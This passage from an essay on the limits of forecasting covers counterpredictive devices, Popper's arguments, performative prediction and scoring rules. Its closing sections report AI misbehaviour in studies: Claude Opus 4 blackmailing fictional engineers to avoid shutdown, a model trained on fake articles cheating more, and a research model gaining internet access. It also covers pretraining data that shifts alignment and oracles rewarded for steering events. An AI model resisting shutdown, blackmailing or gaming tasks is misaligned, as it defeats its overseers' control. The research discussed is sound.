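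A finding is therefore more likely to carry over if it has held at several sizes and if the large model will use the same training methods. Even then, the next model is outside the tested range. Knowing why the finding holds also helps, as with the strength of bone, but researchers rarely have an equally good explanation for why a model misbehaves.

The arithmetic of the mirage dispute also applies to safety tests. Suppose a harmful task has 20 steps, and a small model gets each one right 60 percent of the time, independently. It will complete the task about once in 27,000 attempts, so a safety team that runs it 1,000 times will almost certainly see no successes. A larger model that gets each step right 90 percent of the time will succeed about once in eight attempts. The team would get an earlier warning if it recorded success on each step, but it would still have to guess how much the next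 model will improve on those steps.

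## Can a predictor forecast a world that contains it?

An astronomer can predict an eclipse without affecting the Moon, but many forecasters are part of the system they forecast. For example, an AI company that predicts progress in AI also employs some of the people who make that progress. Better data would not remove the difficulty this creates. Even Laplace's demon, an imaginary intellect that knows every law and the exact state of the universe, would fail at a very simple task if it lived inside the universe and had to announce its predictions.

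### A machine that does the opposite

Ismael (2019), in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, describes a box with a red light and a green light. Someone enters a prediction of which light the box will flash next, and the box flashes the other one. She calls this a counterpredictive device. If p is the prediction and f(p) is the colour that follows it, then

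f(red) = green and f(green) = red.

An announced prediction p is correct only if f(p) = p, where f(p) is the colour that flashes after p is announced. Neither colour meets this condition. A predictor who anticipates the green flash and switches from red to green gets a red flash instead. More knowledge or intelligence doesn't help, because the argument doesn't depend on how much of either the predictor has.

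Announcing odds hardly helps either. A slightly more elaborate device could flash green whenever the announced chance of red was at least 50 percent, and red otherwise. The predictor would never have given the colour that appeared more than a 50 percent chance.

The device is easy to build and deterministic, so a prediction hidden from it can be right every time. Suppose Anna enters "red", and Ben, who has watched her, writes "green" on a piece of paper and puts it in his pocket. Ben is right, but Anna can't enter a correct prediction even if she knows everything Ben knows, including what he wrote.

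### Why would the demon fail?

In a deterministic world, its laws and its complete state at an earlier time determine which light will flash. A demon inside that world who knew both should be able to calculate the answer, yet the device would make the demon's prediction false. Philosophers disagree about which of the demon's supposed powers is impossible.

Ismael answers that no part of the world can have all the information. In Newton's physics, a list of facts about the past never settles the future by itself, because something missing from the list might disturb the device. The demon would also have to know that its list was complete, and further observation can't establish that. In special relativity, nothing travels faster than light, so some influences can reach the device before it flashes but too late for the demon to account for them. If the demon announces its prediction one second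 before the flash, these include the effects of events happening at that moment up to 300,000 km away.

She adds that the prediction is one of the causes of the flash. To calculate the flash, the demon must first work out what it will predict. Doing so gives it a reason to change its prediction, and then it has to start again.

In *Laws, Melodies, and the Paradox of Predictability*, Dorst objects that the demon doesn't need to *know* that its information is complete. It could stop collecting facts, guess that it has them all, and be right. A calculation from the true laws should then give the right answer, but the device would still contradict it. Dorst also imagines a universe that is a grid of cells with clearly labelled edges. He sees no reason why an inhabitant couldn't visit every cell and learn the complete state.

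Dorst thinks the solution lies in what laws of nature are. Many philosophers think laws govern events, but Humeans, named after the philosopher David Hume, think laws only summarise everything that ever happens, including in the future. He compares a Humean law to a melody, which consists of its notes and doesn't produce them. The history of the demon's world includes the demon predicting one colour and the device flashing the other. No true summary of that history could have led the demon to its false prediction, so the demon must have been wrong about the laws.

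Dorst argues that if laws govern, they are more like a stone tablet on which God has written everything that will ever happen. If someone finds the tablet in their garden, looks up the device and enters the colour they read there, they must have misread a plain English word, however carefully they checked it, and nothing explains the mistake.

Dorst accepts that the Humean explanation works only if facts about the future don't exist yet, which is an unusual view for a Humean and may conflict with relativity. The comparison with the tablet is also doubtful. Anything written there for someone to copy into the device is an announced prediction, so God had no true word to write. Predicting the future from a law of nature takes calculation, and to calculate the flash, the demon has to work out how its own calculation will end before it ends. That seems enough to explain its failure, whatever laws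 are. The device is therefore a weak reason to prefer one theory of laws to another, though it is a good reason to doubt that an all-knowing predictor could exist inside the world.

Takács traces the paradox to two 1950 papers by Popper and concludes that scientific determinism contradicts itself. That conclusion is true only if determinism means that someone inside the world could predict everything. The device follows a deterministic rule, and anyone can explain afterwards why it flashed green.

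### Can people make themselves unpredictable?

Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, argued that a person could defeat predictions without hearing them. Suppose a commander can attack through a northern pass, worth 5 to him, or a southern pass, worth 3, and surprising the enemy is worth another 4. Surprise matters more to him than the difference between the passes, so he will always choose the pass the enemy doesn't expect.

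If the commander knows everything that the enemy's analyst knows, he can repeat the analyst's reasoning, see which pass the analyst will predict and choose the other. Scriven concluded that the analyst's information must lead either to a false prediction or to no prediction at all. He distinguished this from a case where a prediction can be made but is kept secret. Secrecy doesn't help the analyst here, because the commander can work out the prediction for himself.

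In 1966 Lewis and Richardson, in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*, found a hidden assumption in this argument. It requires both men to finish calculating, but how much the analyst has to calculate depends on how much the commander does, and the reverse. Suppose, as a simple illustration, that each must work through all of the other's steps and then take one more. If the analyst can take p steps and the commander c steps, both can finish only if

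p ≥ c + 1 and c ≥ p + 1.

Adding these together gives 0 ≥ 2, so at least one of them must fail. If the analyst finishes and the commander doesn't, the prediction is correct. If the analyst can't finish, he has to guess.

Given enough computing power, an analyst could therefore predict any particular commander, and a commander could outwit any particular analyst. Scriven's argument required a commander whom no analyst could predict. Lewis and Richardson considered a commander who could delay his decision until he finished calculating, but if the analyst could also take as long as he needed, neither would ever stop calculating.

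Their reply seems right, and it makes Scriven's supposed limit on all prediction depend on whether the predictor or the person being predicted has more computing power. Announced predictions can still fail, because someone who hears a prediction can defy it without calculating anything.

### Popper's argument about future knowledge

Popper also used the limits of self-prediction against the historicists. His argument has four main steps:

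1. The growth of human knowledge strongly affects the course of history.
2. No scientific predictor, whether a person or a machine, can predict its own future results.
3. A society is a group of interacting predictors, so no society can scientifically predict its own future knowledge.
4. Nobody can therefore scientifically predict the course of history, to the extent that it depends on the growth of knowledge.

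*Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"* (McDonough, 2021) illustrates the conclusion with Thomas Malthus, who predicted that population growth would lead to mass starvation. Malthus couldn't have known what people would later learn about farming and birth control. McDonough thinks the argument works against Marx, who claimed to be doing science, but not against Oswald Spengler, who relied on intuition in *The Decline of the West*. Popper did limit his conclusion to scientific prediction, but a prophecy is no more reliable when its author doesn't claim to be doing science.

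Popper considered the second step decisive. He found it convincing that "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow", but admitted that this was not a proof. He gave a proof in *The Open Universe* and credited the technique to Alan Turing. In outline, a predictor that tries to calculate its own future result gets the answer too late for it to count as a prediction.

This isn't true of every result. A computer that prints one decimal digit of 1/7 every second takes eleven and a half days to reach the millionth, but it can work out at once that this digit will be 8, because the digits repeat in a cycle of six. Popper could answer that the computer then already has the result, so it is no longer a future one. But that makes the second step almost true by definition, because it then means only that nobody can learn something before they learn it.

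The third step also has a gap, because members of a society don't all know the same things. A drug company that has seen the results of its own trial can predict what doctors will read next year. Popper's conclusion holds for what nobody has discovered yet, but a great deal of history depends on how existing knowledge spreads.

### What can anyone know about a future discovery?

The philosopher Peter Urbach challenged Popper's case in a 1978 paper, *Is Any of Popper's Arguments against Historicism Valid?* Whether Popper's arguments are valid depends largely on what his conclusion about future knowledge means.

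People can sometimes predict roughly when they will learn something, what it will cost and the most information it could contain, without knowing the content. In 1990 the organisers of the Human Genome Project planned to spend 15 years and about $3 billion on reading the sequence of human DNA. They announced in 2003 that they had finished, although some difficult stretches took other researchers until 2022. The organisers could not have written down the sequence in 1990, but they knew that it had about 3 billion letters, each one of four kinds, so it would take at most 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes, to store.

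Existing knowledge can also rule out some future discoveries. Nobody will find a way to square the circle with a ruler and compass, because mathematicians have proved that there isn't one.

A more modest claim is that nobody can know the content of a discovery before someone makes it. This is much harder to deny, but it leaves room for good guesses. In 1871 the chemist Dmitri Mendeleev predicted an undiscovered element with an atomic weight of about 68. Four years later another chemist discovered gallium, whose atomic weight is 69.7. Rosenberg (1993), in *Scientific innovation and the limits of social scientific prediction*, agrees with the logical positivists that a claim must pass tests of prediction before it counts as scientific knowledge. By that standard, Mendeleev had only a conjecture until 1875. He had good reasons for it, and it correctly predicted what chemists would discover,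 although he also predicted several elements that don't exist.

The modest claim is therefore true if "know" means having tested knowledge, but a forecaster often needs only reasonable odds. Mendeleev could give them for undiscovered elements because the known ones formed a pattern with gaps. In 1871 nobody could have foreseen nuclear fission this way, because chemists did not yet know that atoms had nuclei.

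Popper's fourth step also depends on how much of the future will be affected by new knowledge. Ćirković and Walker (2021), in *Induction Ain't What It Used to Be*, argue that this share is growing. Astronomers expect Halley's Comet to pass closest to the Sun on 28 July 2061. Ćirković and Walker think this prediction deserves less confidence than the one made in 1945 for the comet's 1986 return, even though instruments and methods have improved, because by 2061 many countries and companies may be able to knock the comet off course. They expect intelligent action to affect more and more of the universe and make it harder to predict, though some predictions will still be possible.

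The comet forecast does face a small risk, but intelligent action can also make things more predictable. For example, a space agency could correct the comet's path to make it arrive on time. Whether technology makes the future harder to predict depends on what people use it for and whether they agree.

### The dispute over the far future

Longtermists believe that improving the far future is one of the most important things people can do now. Masrani's *Why longtermism isn't an idea that could save one hundred billion trillion lives* uses Popper's argument to attack this view. It replies to several critics, including Max Daniel of Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute.

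Daniel argued that people already plan for a future that depends on unknown discoveries. The effects of climate change in 2100, for instance, will depend on progress in batteries, nuclear fusion and carbon capture, but nobody concludes that climate policy is pointless. Popper had explicitly allowed conditional predictions, and Daniel saw no reason why longtermists couldn't manage with only those. He thought predicting the arrival of dangerous AI was the same kind of problem as predicting the climate, though harder.

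Masrani replied that forecasting AI is a different kind of problem from forecasting the climate, because climate forecasts are based on physical laws and AI forecasts only on trends. Trends can stop, so a child who grows one foot in the first year and two in the second won't be fifty feet tall at fifty.

Daniel and Masrani even drew opposite lessons from the same failed forecasts, the warnings of famine and collapse in *The Population Bomb* (1968) and *The Limits to Growth* (1972). Daniel thought they showed the danger of planning only around the parts of the future that seem predictable, while Masrani thought they showed what happens when people treat trends as laws.

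Daniel is right that Popper's argument doesn't rule out planning for the far future, since a plan can rest on conditional predictions. But some conditionals are much better supported than others. Physics connects a given amount of carbon dioxide to a range of warming. One of Daniel's examples was that if Moore's law continued, people could buy a computer with as much computing power as a brain for a certain price by a certain year. The arithmetic is sound, but it doesn't establish what anyone could do with the computer. Masrani's distinction between laws and trends is therefore a good reason to examine each conditional about AI, but not to reject them all.

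Critics have also used Popper's argument against *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems rapidly speed up AI research. One objection is that the scenario forecasts the creation of knowledge, and that such forecasts are impossible in principle. Another is that language models can only recombine what people have already written, whereas people can, in the physicist David Deutsch's view, create explanations that were not contained in past data.

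Defenders of such forecasts answered that prediction can't be impossible, because some people have good records in forecasting tournaments. The critics replied that none of those forecasters had ever predicted the content of a scientific discovery. But *AI 2027* didn't need to do that to forecast the pace of research, because its timeline model estimated the combined effect of many future discoveries without describing them. The estimate could still be badly wrong, since the effect depends partly on what the discoveries turn out to be.

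The objection about language models looks weaker now that they have produced original mathematics, although a proof isn't necessarily an explanation in Deutsch's sense. The defenders also pointed out that if nobody can predict what superintelligence will do, nobody can be confident that it will be safe. Popper's argument counts equally against confident warnings and confident reassurances if both depend on the content of future discoveries.

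### What have mathematicians proved?

Turing proved in 1936 that no program can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. If such a program existed, someone could write a second program that used the first to check whether it would itself stop, and then did the opposite, running forever if the answer was yes and stopping if the answer was no. Dorst points out that this argument has the same structure as the paradox of the coloured lights.

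Cristopher Moore's *Unpredictability and Undecidability in Dynamical Systems* (1990) extended Turing's result to moving objects by showing that a single particle moving in three dimensions can act as a computer. The digits of the particle's starting position store the program and the data, and its motion carries out the program's steps. Predicting whether the particle will ever enter a certain region is then equivalent to predicting whether the program will ever stop. No general method can do this for every starting position, even if the forecaster knows the position exactly.

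Moore's result still allows forecasts up to a fixed time, since anyone can find where the particle will be after a thousand steps by calculating those steps. Many individual cases also remain easy to answer. And the particle stores its program in an unlimited number of exact digits, which the slightest disturbance would corrupt. Real forecasters usually want to know what will happen by some date in a system full of disturbances, where the growth of errors is likely to stop them before Moore's result does.

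David Wolpert's *Physical Limits of Inference* (2008) covers any device that answers questions about the world it belongs to, whether or not that world is deterministic. Let Y be the device's answer, +1 for yes and −1 for no, and let g be the correct answer. The device can infer g if it has some setting that guarantees Y = g. Now ask it whether its answer will be no. The correct answer is yes if the device answers no, and no if it answers yes, so g = −Y. To be right, the device would need

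Y = −Y,

which is impossible for +1 and −1. Ismael uses almost the same question to show how the paradox resembles puzzles about self-reference.

Wolpert also proved that if two devices can be set up independently, at most one of them can work out how the other would answer every question. This fits Lewis and Richardson's reply to Scriven, in which the analyst and the commander can't both out-calculate each other.

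These theorems rule out a perfect predictor of everything, but they set no useful limit on how accurate an imperfect one can be. If a device answers a thousand questions about tomorrow and only one is about its own answer, it could still get the other 999 right. Someone would need evidence about a particular economy or technology to show that forecasts of it must be poor.

### Discoveries by AI systems

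Developers can predict what an AI system will do by running a copy of it first. If the copy gets the same input and rounding errors don't interfere, it will do what the original is going to do. Like Ben's piece of paper, this method can fail if the original learns the result and has a reason to defy it. A system that could work out what the test would show might defy it without being told. The outcome would then depend on which side could calculate more, as with the commander and the analyst.

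Running a copy of a system doesn't reveal its discoveries in advance, because the copy would have to make them first. A developer planning to train a model for medical research can roughly predict the training cost and can often estimate the model's loss. But if the model later finds a new treatment, nobody could have listed its ingredients in the plan except by guessing. A plan that depends on one particular discovery, such as a method for making superintelligence safe, is therefore much riskier than a plan that would work with any of several discoveries.

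The rate of discovery is sometimes easier to predict than what will be discovered. A forecaster can count how many problems from a fixed list AI systems solve each month and extrapolate, without knowing any of the solutions. But the rate can fall when the easy problems run out or rise when someone finds a better method, and that method may be a discovery nobody could have described beforehand.

Bounds can be more secure because they don't depend on how a discovery works. For example, any controller that a future AI system might invent for the same pinball game would need at least 2.3 bits of information per bounce. The system could still get around this limit by changing the game, for instance by moving the disks closer together so that errors grow less between bounces.

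## How does a published forecast change what happens?

People often change their plans when they hear a forecast, though hardly anyone does so to make it false. A forecast is reflexive if publishing it changes the chance that it comes true.

### Bank runs and heeded warnings

The sociologist Merton gave the best-known example in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948). A sound bank has lent out most of its deposits, as banks do. People start to fear that it is in trouble, perhaps because an unusually large crowd happens to turn up on the same day, as in the retelling in *The Sociology Everyone Knows* (Everyday Sociology Blog, 2019). Depositors rush to withdraw their money, the bank can't call in its loans fast enough, and it fails. Merton called this a self-fulfilling prophecy, meaning a belief that is false at first but makes people act in ways that make it true. He thought such prophecies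 led to a "reign of error", because the prophet can point to the failed bank as proof that he was right from the start.

According to *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2009), Merton applied the idea mainly to racial discrimination. White trade unionists, for instance, kept black workers out of their unions on the grounds that they would break strikes. Some of those workers, shut out of other jobs, then took strikers' jobs.

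A self-defeating forecast, by contrast, leads people to prevent what it predicts. For example, a hydrologist predicts that a river will flood a town on Friday, so the residents pile up sandbags and the town stays dry. Popper called both self-fulfilling and self-defeating influence the Oedipus effect, after the legendary king whose parents abandoned him because of a prophecy and so helped it come true.

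By Merton's definition, a self-fulfilling prophecy must start out false, so a run on a bank that was already insolvent does not qualify. Distinguishing it from a run that ruins a solvent bank requires working out what would have happened if nobody had been afraid. Every claim that a forecast caused or prevented something likewise depends on what would have happened without the forecast.

### Can a public forecast be right?

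In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible, because people who hear a forecast can act on it and make it false. Two 1954 papers responded to this kind of argument, and both argued that a forecaster can allow for the reaction in advance. One was by Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and the other was by Herbert Simon, on how polls affect elections. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) traces the debate from Morgenstern onward.

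Let p be the risk that a forecaster announces and f(p) the true risk once people have reacted. As with the coloured lights, the announcement is right only if

f(p) = p.

Mathematicians call such a value a fixed point. Here it will be called a stable forecast, because it stays true after people hear it.

Suppose that health officials announce the risk of a serious outbreak, and that people take more care the higher the number is, so that f(p) = 0.6 − 0.5p. If the officials announce 60 percent, people become so careful that the true risk is only 30 percent. If they announce 30 percent, it is 45 percent. To find the stable forecast, they solve

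p = 0.6 − 0.5p, so 1.5p = 0.6 and p = 0.4.

If they announce 40 percent, the risk is 40 percent.

A stable forecast exists whenever f is continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the announcement never makes the true risk jump. The difference f(p) − p can't be negative at p = 0, because no risk is below zero, and can't be positive at p = 1, because no risk is above one. Since the difference is also continuous, it must equal zero, so f(p) = p, for some p from 0 to 1. For forecasts of many quantities at once, Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon used a more general result, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem.

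Grunberg and Modigliani seem too optimistic in concluding that the main difficulty in social prediction lies in private, unpublished forecasts. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that the forecaster has to know the whole of f, including how far people will believe the announcement. If people react only half as strongly as the officials expect, then f(p) = 0.6 − 0.25p. Announcing 40 percent then leaves a risk of 50 percent, and the stable forecast is 48 percent. The theorem guarantees that a correct announcement exists, but it doesn't help the officials measure how much people trust them.

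*On the predictability of economic events* (Jordan, 1980) models an economy under uncertainty. It shows that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data, even if the economy is otherwise well behaved.

### When no announcement is right

Now suppose that only the government reacts. It does nothing if the announced risk is below 50 percent. At 50 percent or more it steps in and cuts the risk from 60 percent to 10 percent:

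f(p) = 0.6 if p < 0.5, and f(p) = 0.1 if p ≥ 0.5.

Announcing a risk below 50 percent leaves a true risk of 60 percent, and announcing 50 percent or more leaves a true risk of 10 percent. Even a forecaster who knows everything about the danger and the government therefore can't announce an accurate number, because f jumps at 50 percent and never equals p.

Morgenstern's claim therefore holds for only some reactions. Large crowds tend to smooth out such jumps. If a million people have different, well-spread thresholds, a slightly higher forecast changes the behaviour of only a few of them. A single powerful actor with a published threshold is a much bigger problem for forecasters.

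Perdomo proved that forecasters can achieve a weaker kind of accuracy, even when the reaction to a forecast changes abruptly, by choosing their forecasts partly at random. Suppose a forecaster faces the same government many times, and announces 49 percent on 78 percent of occasions and 50 percent on the rest. Harm follows the lower forecast 60 percent of the time and the higher one 10 percent of the time, which comes to about 49 percent overall, the same as the average forecast. But each forecast is badly wrong, and the match appears only if 49 and 50 percent are treated as practically the same forecast, so this kind of accuracy doesn't help with an event that happens only once.

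### When several announcements are right

Bank runs have the opposite problem. Suppose that the announced chance of a bank's failure is p and that the true chance becomes

f(p) = 3p² − 2p³.

Announcing a 20 percent chance that the bank will fail reassures people and makes the true chance 10 percent, while announcing 80 percent frightens them and makes it 90 percent. The forecast matches the true chance only at 0, 50 and 100 percent. The 50 percent forecast is unstable, because announcing 51 percent would make the true chance 51.5 percent, and each correction would move the forecast further from 50. The other two are stable. Either of them would be accurate if announced, so accuracy gives no reason to prefer one, and the forecaster's choice between them determines whether the bank fails.

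Palacio-Vera attributes the difference to the kind of people involved. "Hermits" do the opposite of what they expect others to do, like drivers who avoid a road because they expect a traffic jam. "Trackers" do the same as others, like depositors in a bank run. In his model, if there are enough hermits, forecasters can publish a correct forecast whenever they could have made a correct private one. Because people learn from their own mistakes, this holds even if the forecasters don't know how many people will believe the forecast. With trackers, a public forecast can be correct even if no private one could be, but only if people believe it.

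A correct forecast can also be useless. In the extreme case, an event's probability becomes whatever the forecaster announces, so that f(p) = p. A forecaster who always announces 50 percent is then perfectly accurate on average, but each event is as unpredictable as a coin toss. Announcing 0 or 100 percent would be just as accurate and would remove the uncertainty. Perdomo proved a general version of this, in which forecasts match the outcomes in every respect and explain none of the variation in them.

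### Models that change their own data

Many forecasts now come from machine-learning models, which developers retrain as new data arrive. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies what happens when a model's predictions influence those data. For example, if a bank's model rates a borrower as risky, the bank charges more interest, which makes the borrower more likely to default.

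"Performative Prediction" distinguishes two goals. A model is performatively stable if no other model would do better on the data that appear once people have reacted to it, so retraining on those data leaves it unchanged. A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest error when each model is judged on the data that appear after people react to that model.

One of their examples, a biased coin, shows that the two can differ. With convenient numbers, announcing a chance p of heads makes the true chance q = 0.6 + 0.2p. The stable forecast is 75 percent. The expected squared error of any forecast is

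q(1 − q) + (q − p)²,

where the first term measures how uncertain the outcome is and the second how far the forecast is from the truth. At 75 percent, the second term is zero and the total is 0.1875. At 83.3 percent, the true chance is only 76.7 percent, so the forecast is wrong by almost seven points. Yet the total falls to 0.1833, the lowest possible, because the exaggeration makes heads more certain.

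Repeated retraining does not always reach a stable model. Perdomo and colleagues proved that it does if

ε < γ/β.

The sensitivity ε is the most that the data can shift for each unit of change in the model's parameters. The smoothness β limits how quickly the slope of the error curve can change when the parameters or the data change. The convexity γ is the least that the curve bends upwards, so when γ is large, error rises quickly as the parameters move away from the best model. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance from the stable model by at most εβ/γ.

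If the model is a single number and the error is half the squared difference, β and γ both equal 1. Retraining then settles if changing the forecast by one point always moves the outcome by less than one point. In the outbreak example ε is 0.5, so if the officials corrected each forecast to match the last result, their forecasts would go from 60 to 30, 45, 37.5, 41.25 and so on, and approach 40 percent. If the true risk were 1 − 1.2p, the stable forecast would be about 45 percent, but officials who started at 50 would go to 40, then 52, then 38, and keep getting further away. With the government's threshold, they would alternate between 10 and 60 percent forever.

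Retraining can fail if any of the condition's assumptions doesn't hold, though it won't always fail. When the reaction is weak (ε is small) and γ is not small, stable and optimal models are also close together, so a developer who finds one has nearly found the other.

### Can scoring rules keep forecasters honest?

A proper scoring rule, such as squared error, gives forecasters their best expected score when they report exactly what they believe. This guarantee assumes that the forecast doesn't affect the outcome. When it does, forecasters gain both by being accurate and by making the outcome more predictable, as a comment on *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points* explains. The coin forecaster who says 83 percent gives up some accuracy to make the outcome more predictable.

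*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) shows that for yes-or-no questions, if the forecaster's influence is limited, a scoring rule can bring the forecaster's best answer as close as desired to a stable forecast. The paper also proves that this is impossible when there are more than two outcomes. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) considers audits, in which an investigator can sometimes check what the forecaster really knew, for example by demanding documents. In that model, a simple class of scoring rules removes the reward for manipulation.

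*Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) takes another approach, in which several forecasters compete in a zero-sum contest, where one can gain only what another loses. Making an event more predictable helps all of them equally, so nobody gains from it. The paper traces the worry about manipulation to research on "oracle" AI, a system that only answers questions. Training such a system for accuracy alone could reward it for steering events.

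None of these rules solves the problem of the bank, where "the bank is safe" and "the bank will fail" are both honest forecasts. Someone has to decide which outcome is better.

### Moore's law, the race and the slowdowns

In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded the chipmaker Intel, observed that the number of components on a chip had been doubling every year, and predicted that this would continue for another decade. In 1975 he revised the forecast to a doubling every two years. From the 1990s the industry published roadmaps of what each stage of manufacturing would have to achieve, and by when, to keep up that pace. Companies that made chips, lenses and chemicals could all aim for the same date. Moore came to regard his forecast, known as Moore's law, as more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy, because every company knew that it would fall behind if it didn't keep to the predicted pace.

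The chip industry's roadmaps are good evidence that Moore's law guided what companies did. Nobody knows how much faster chips improved as a result, because there is no comparable industry that developed without the forecast. Companies also can't overcome every technical obstacle by setting a target. Intel's 10-nanometre chips reached mass production several years late, although the company had strong reasons to keep to its schedule.

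Many people claim that forecasts of powerful AI drive a race to build it. Anyone who believes that the first superintelligence will give its owner a decisive advantage has a reason to hurry. Some testimony supports this claim. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in 2023 that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had warned about AI for many years, had interested many people in building it and been critical to the decision to start OpenAI. In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build human-level AI.

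AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) argues that such forecasts also influence where money goes. Its examples include $336 million that the funder Open Philanthropy has directed to alignment research, which tries to make AI systems act as their developers intend. That money went to the work that the warnings called for, so it is weak evidence about whether the warnings sped up AI itself. Nobody has measured how much of the AI race comes from forecasts. AI companies also expect large profits, and they would compete for customers even if nobody had forecast superintelligence.

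The link between forecast and action is clearer in some of the slowdowns of 2026. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI-accelerated progress, which applies if the company observes the acceleration or expects it. In a securities filing that November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold because of what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than what it had observed in current models. Later that month its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay. An expectation therefore seems to have changed what a developer did, although the only evidence is the company's account of its own reasons. OpenAI's pause in September, by contrast, followed an incident in which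 a research model gained limited internet access.

Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in December 2026 that Anthropic's delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. If so, a forecast of when those capabilities will arrive would still be almost right after Anthropic acted on it. A long pause by every leading developer could make the same forecast badly wrong.

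### Do stories about dangerous AI make AI dangerous?

Language models learn from text that includes science fiction about murderous machines and research on how AI might deceive people. In *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI*, the DeepMind researcher Alexander Turner argued that a model trained to predict such text may become more likely to behave as the text describes. Turner has also said the idea is still "pretty hypothetical", according to Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*.

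Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by training four 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on about 550 billion tokens of text. One learned from ordinary web text, and another from text with most discussion of AI removed. The other two learned from ordinary text plus millions of synthetic documents, about 1 percent of the total, in which AI systems faced important choices. The AI systems behaved badly in the documents for one model and well in those for the other.

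The team then asked the models thousands of questions, each with two possible answers. One answer was harmful but would help an AI system pursue goals of its own, such as avoiding shutdown. The table shows how often each model chose the harmful answer. The synthetic documents described situations like those in the first set of questions, but not like those in the second.

| Training text | Questions like the synthetic documents | Questions from textbooks |
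|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

The good examples had a large effect that carried over to unfamiliar questions, while the bad examples had a small effect that did not. Removing text about AI helped, but the filter took out neutral discussion as well as warnings, so the result doesn't show that removing the warnings made the difference. The team had the resources for only one training run of each kind, so it could not measure how much the results vary by chance, although it cites recent work suggesting that training is surprisingly stable from run to run.

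All four models then had the same further training in how to behave as assistants. When told to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on ordinary text gave harmful answers 34 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for the model given good examples. The model given bad examples also did better than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that seeing bad behaviour early may make it easier to train away. But bad examples left a lasting increase in harmful answers in some versions of the experiment that added them only near the end of pretraining.

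In March 2026 OpenAI tried the same documents on a larger model, about the size of its o4-mini, and then trained it to reason through mathematics and coding problems. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports small differences in the expected direction on Tice's questions. On more realistic conversations, the models given good and bad examples mostly scored about the same, and both did at least as well as a model given neither. On tests where the models acted as agents, the three did not differ significantly on average. The team had left out safety training to isolate the effect of the documents, so a finished product may not show the same results.

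Critics have complained that the scenario *AI 2027* might help cause what it describes. The AI Futures Project, which published the scenario, replied in *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*. The reply cites a 2025 experiment at Anthropic in which researchers trained Claude on fake articles describing it as a habitual cheat. Claude then cheated more on a difficult task, but even simple further training on its behaviour removed most of the effect. The group also argues that one more scenario adds very little to the training text, and that developers can filter the text or add better examples if the problem proves real. Developers' control over the text makes this case different from a bank run, in which nobody controls what the depositors hear.

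Anthropic made a much stronger causal claim in May 2026. In tests the year before, its Claude Opus 4 model had blackmailed fictional engineers in up to 96 percent of runs to avoid being shut down. Leistner (2026) reported that the company thought online stories about evil AI had caused this behavior.

The experiments in Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* support a narrower conclusion, that text can change a model's misbehaviour, whatever originally caused it. When the company ran a reduced version of its later training on a smaller model, the misbehaviour fell only slightly. This suggests that the tendency came from pretraining and that later training had failed to remove it. But the pretraining text also contains many stories of people who blackmail each other or fight for survival, and this experiment can't separate their influence from that of stories about AI. In another experiment, documents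 about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, combined with stories about admirable AI, cut blackmail from 65 to 19 percent.

Some people hope to use the effect deliberately. *Examples of self-fulfilling prophecies in AI alignment* mentions a $5,000 grant to Aaron Silverbook for about five thousand novels in which AI turns out well. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, give a reason for caution. They trained a model of about 110 billion parameters on documents about dispatchers who follow a fair-trading charter, then on 8,192 examples in which following the charter and maximising profit led to the same choice. When the charter and profit conflicted, the model followed the charter 90 percent of the time. After the team replaced 164 of the 8,192 examples with ones that favoured profit, the rate fell to 13 percent, although the model still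 endorsed the charter in conversation.

If a few contrary examples can easily override good stories, they can presumably override bad ones too. Experiments have shown that text about AI can change how a model answers similar questions, and sometimes how it behaves in different tests, but nobody has shown that published warnings make deployed AI systems more dangerous.

### How to score a warning that worked

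A warning that helps prevent harm can score worse than an uninformed guess. If a forecaster announces a 60 percent risk and the government steps in and prevents the harm, the forecaster gets a squared-error penalty of 0.36, while someone who knew nothing and said 50 percent gets only 0.25.

It is fairer to treat the warning as two conditional predictions, a 60 percent risk if the government does nothing and a 10 percent risk if it acts. Both can be true at once, so the government's threshold no longer makes a correct forecast impossible. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) describes rules for scoring such forecasts. The forecaster submits a forecast F for every possible action and receives a score S(F, a, y), which depends on the action taken, a, and the outcome that follows, y. Under squared error, if the government acts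 and the predicted event does not happen, the penalty for the 10 percent prediction is only 0.01.

When a government acts on a warning, the prediction of what would have happened without action remains untested. A forecaster who wanted the government to act could have said 90 percent instead of 60 and received the same score. The absence of harm doesn't prove that the warning was right, since by that reasoning no heeded warning could ever be wrong. Evidence about what would have happened without action has to come from elsewhere, such as places that ignored the warning.

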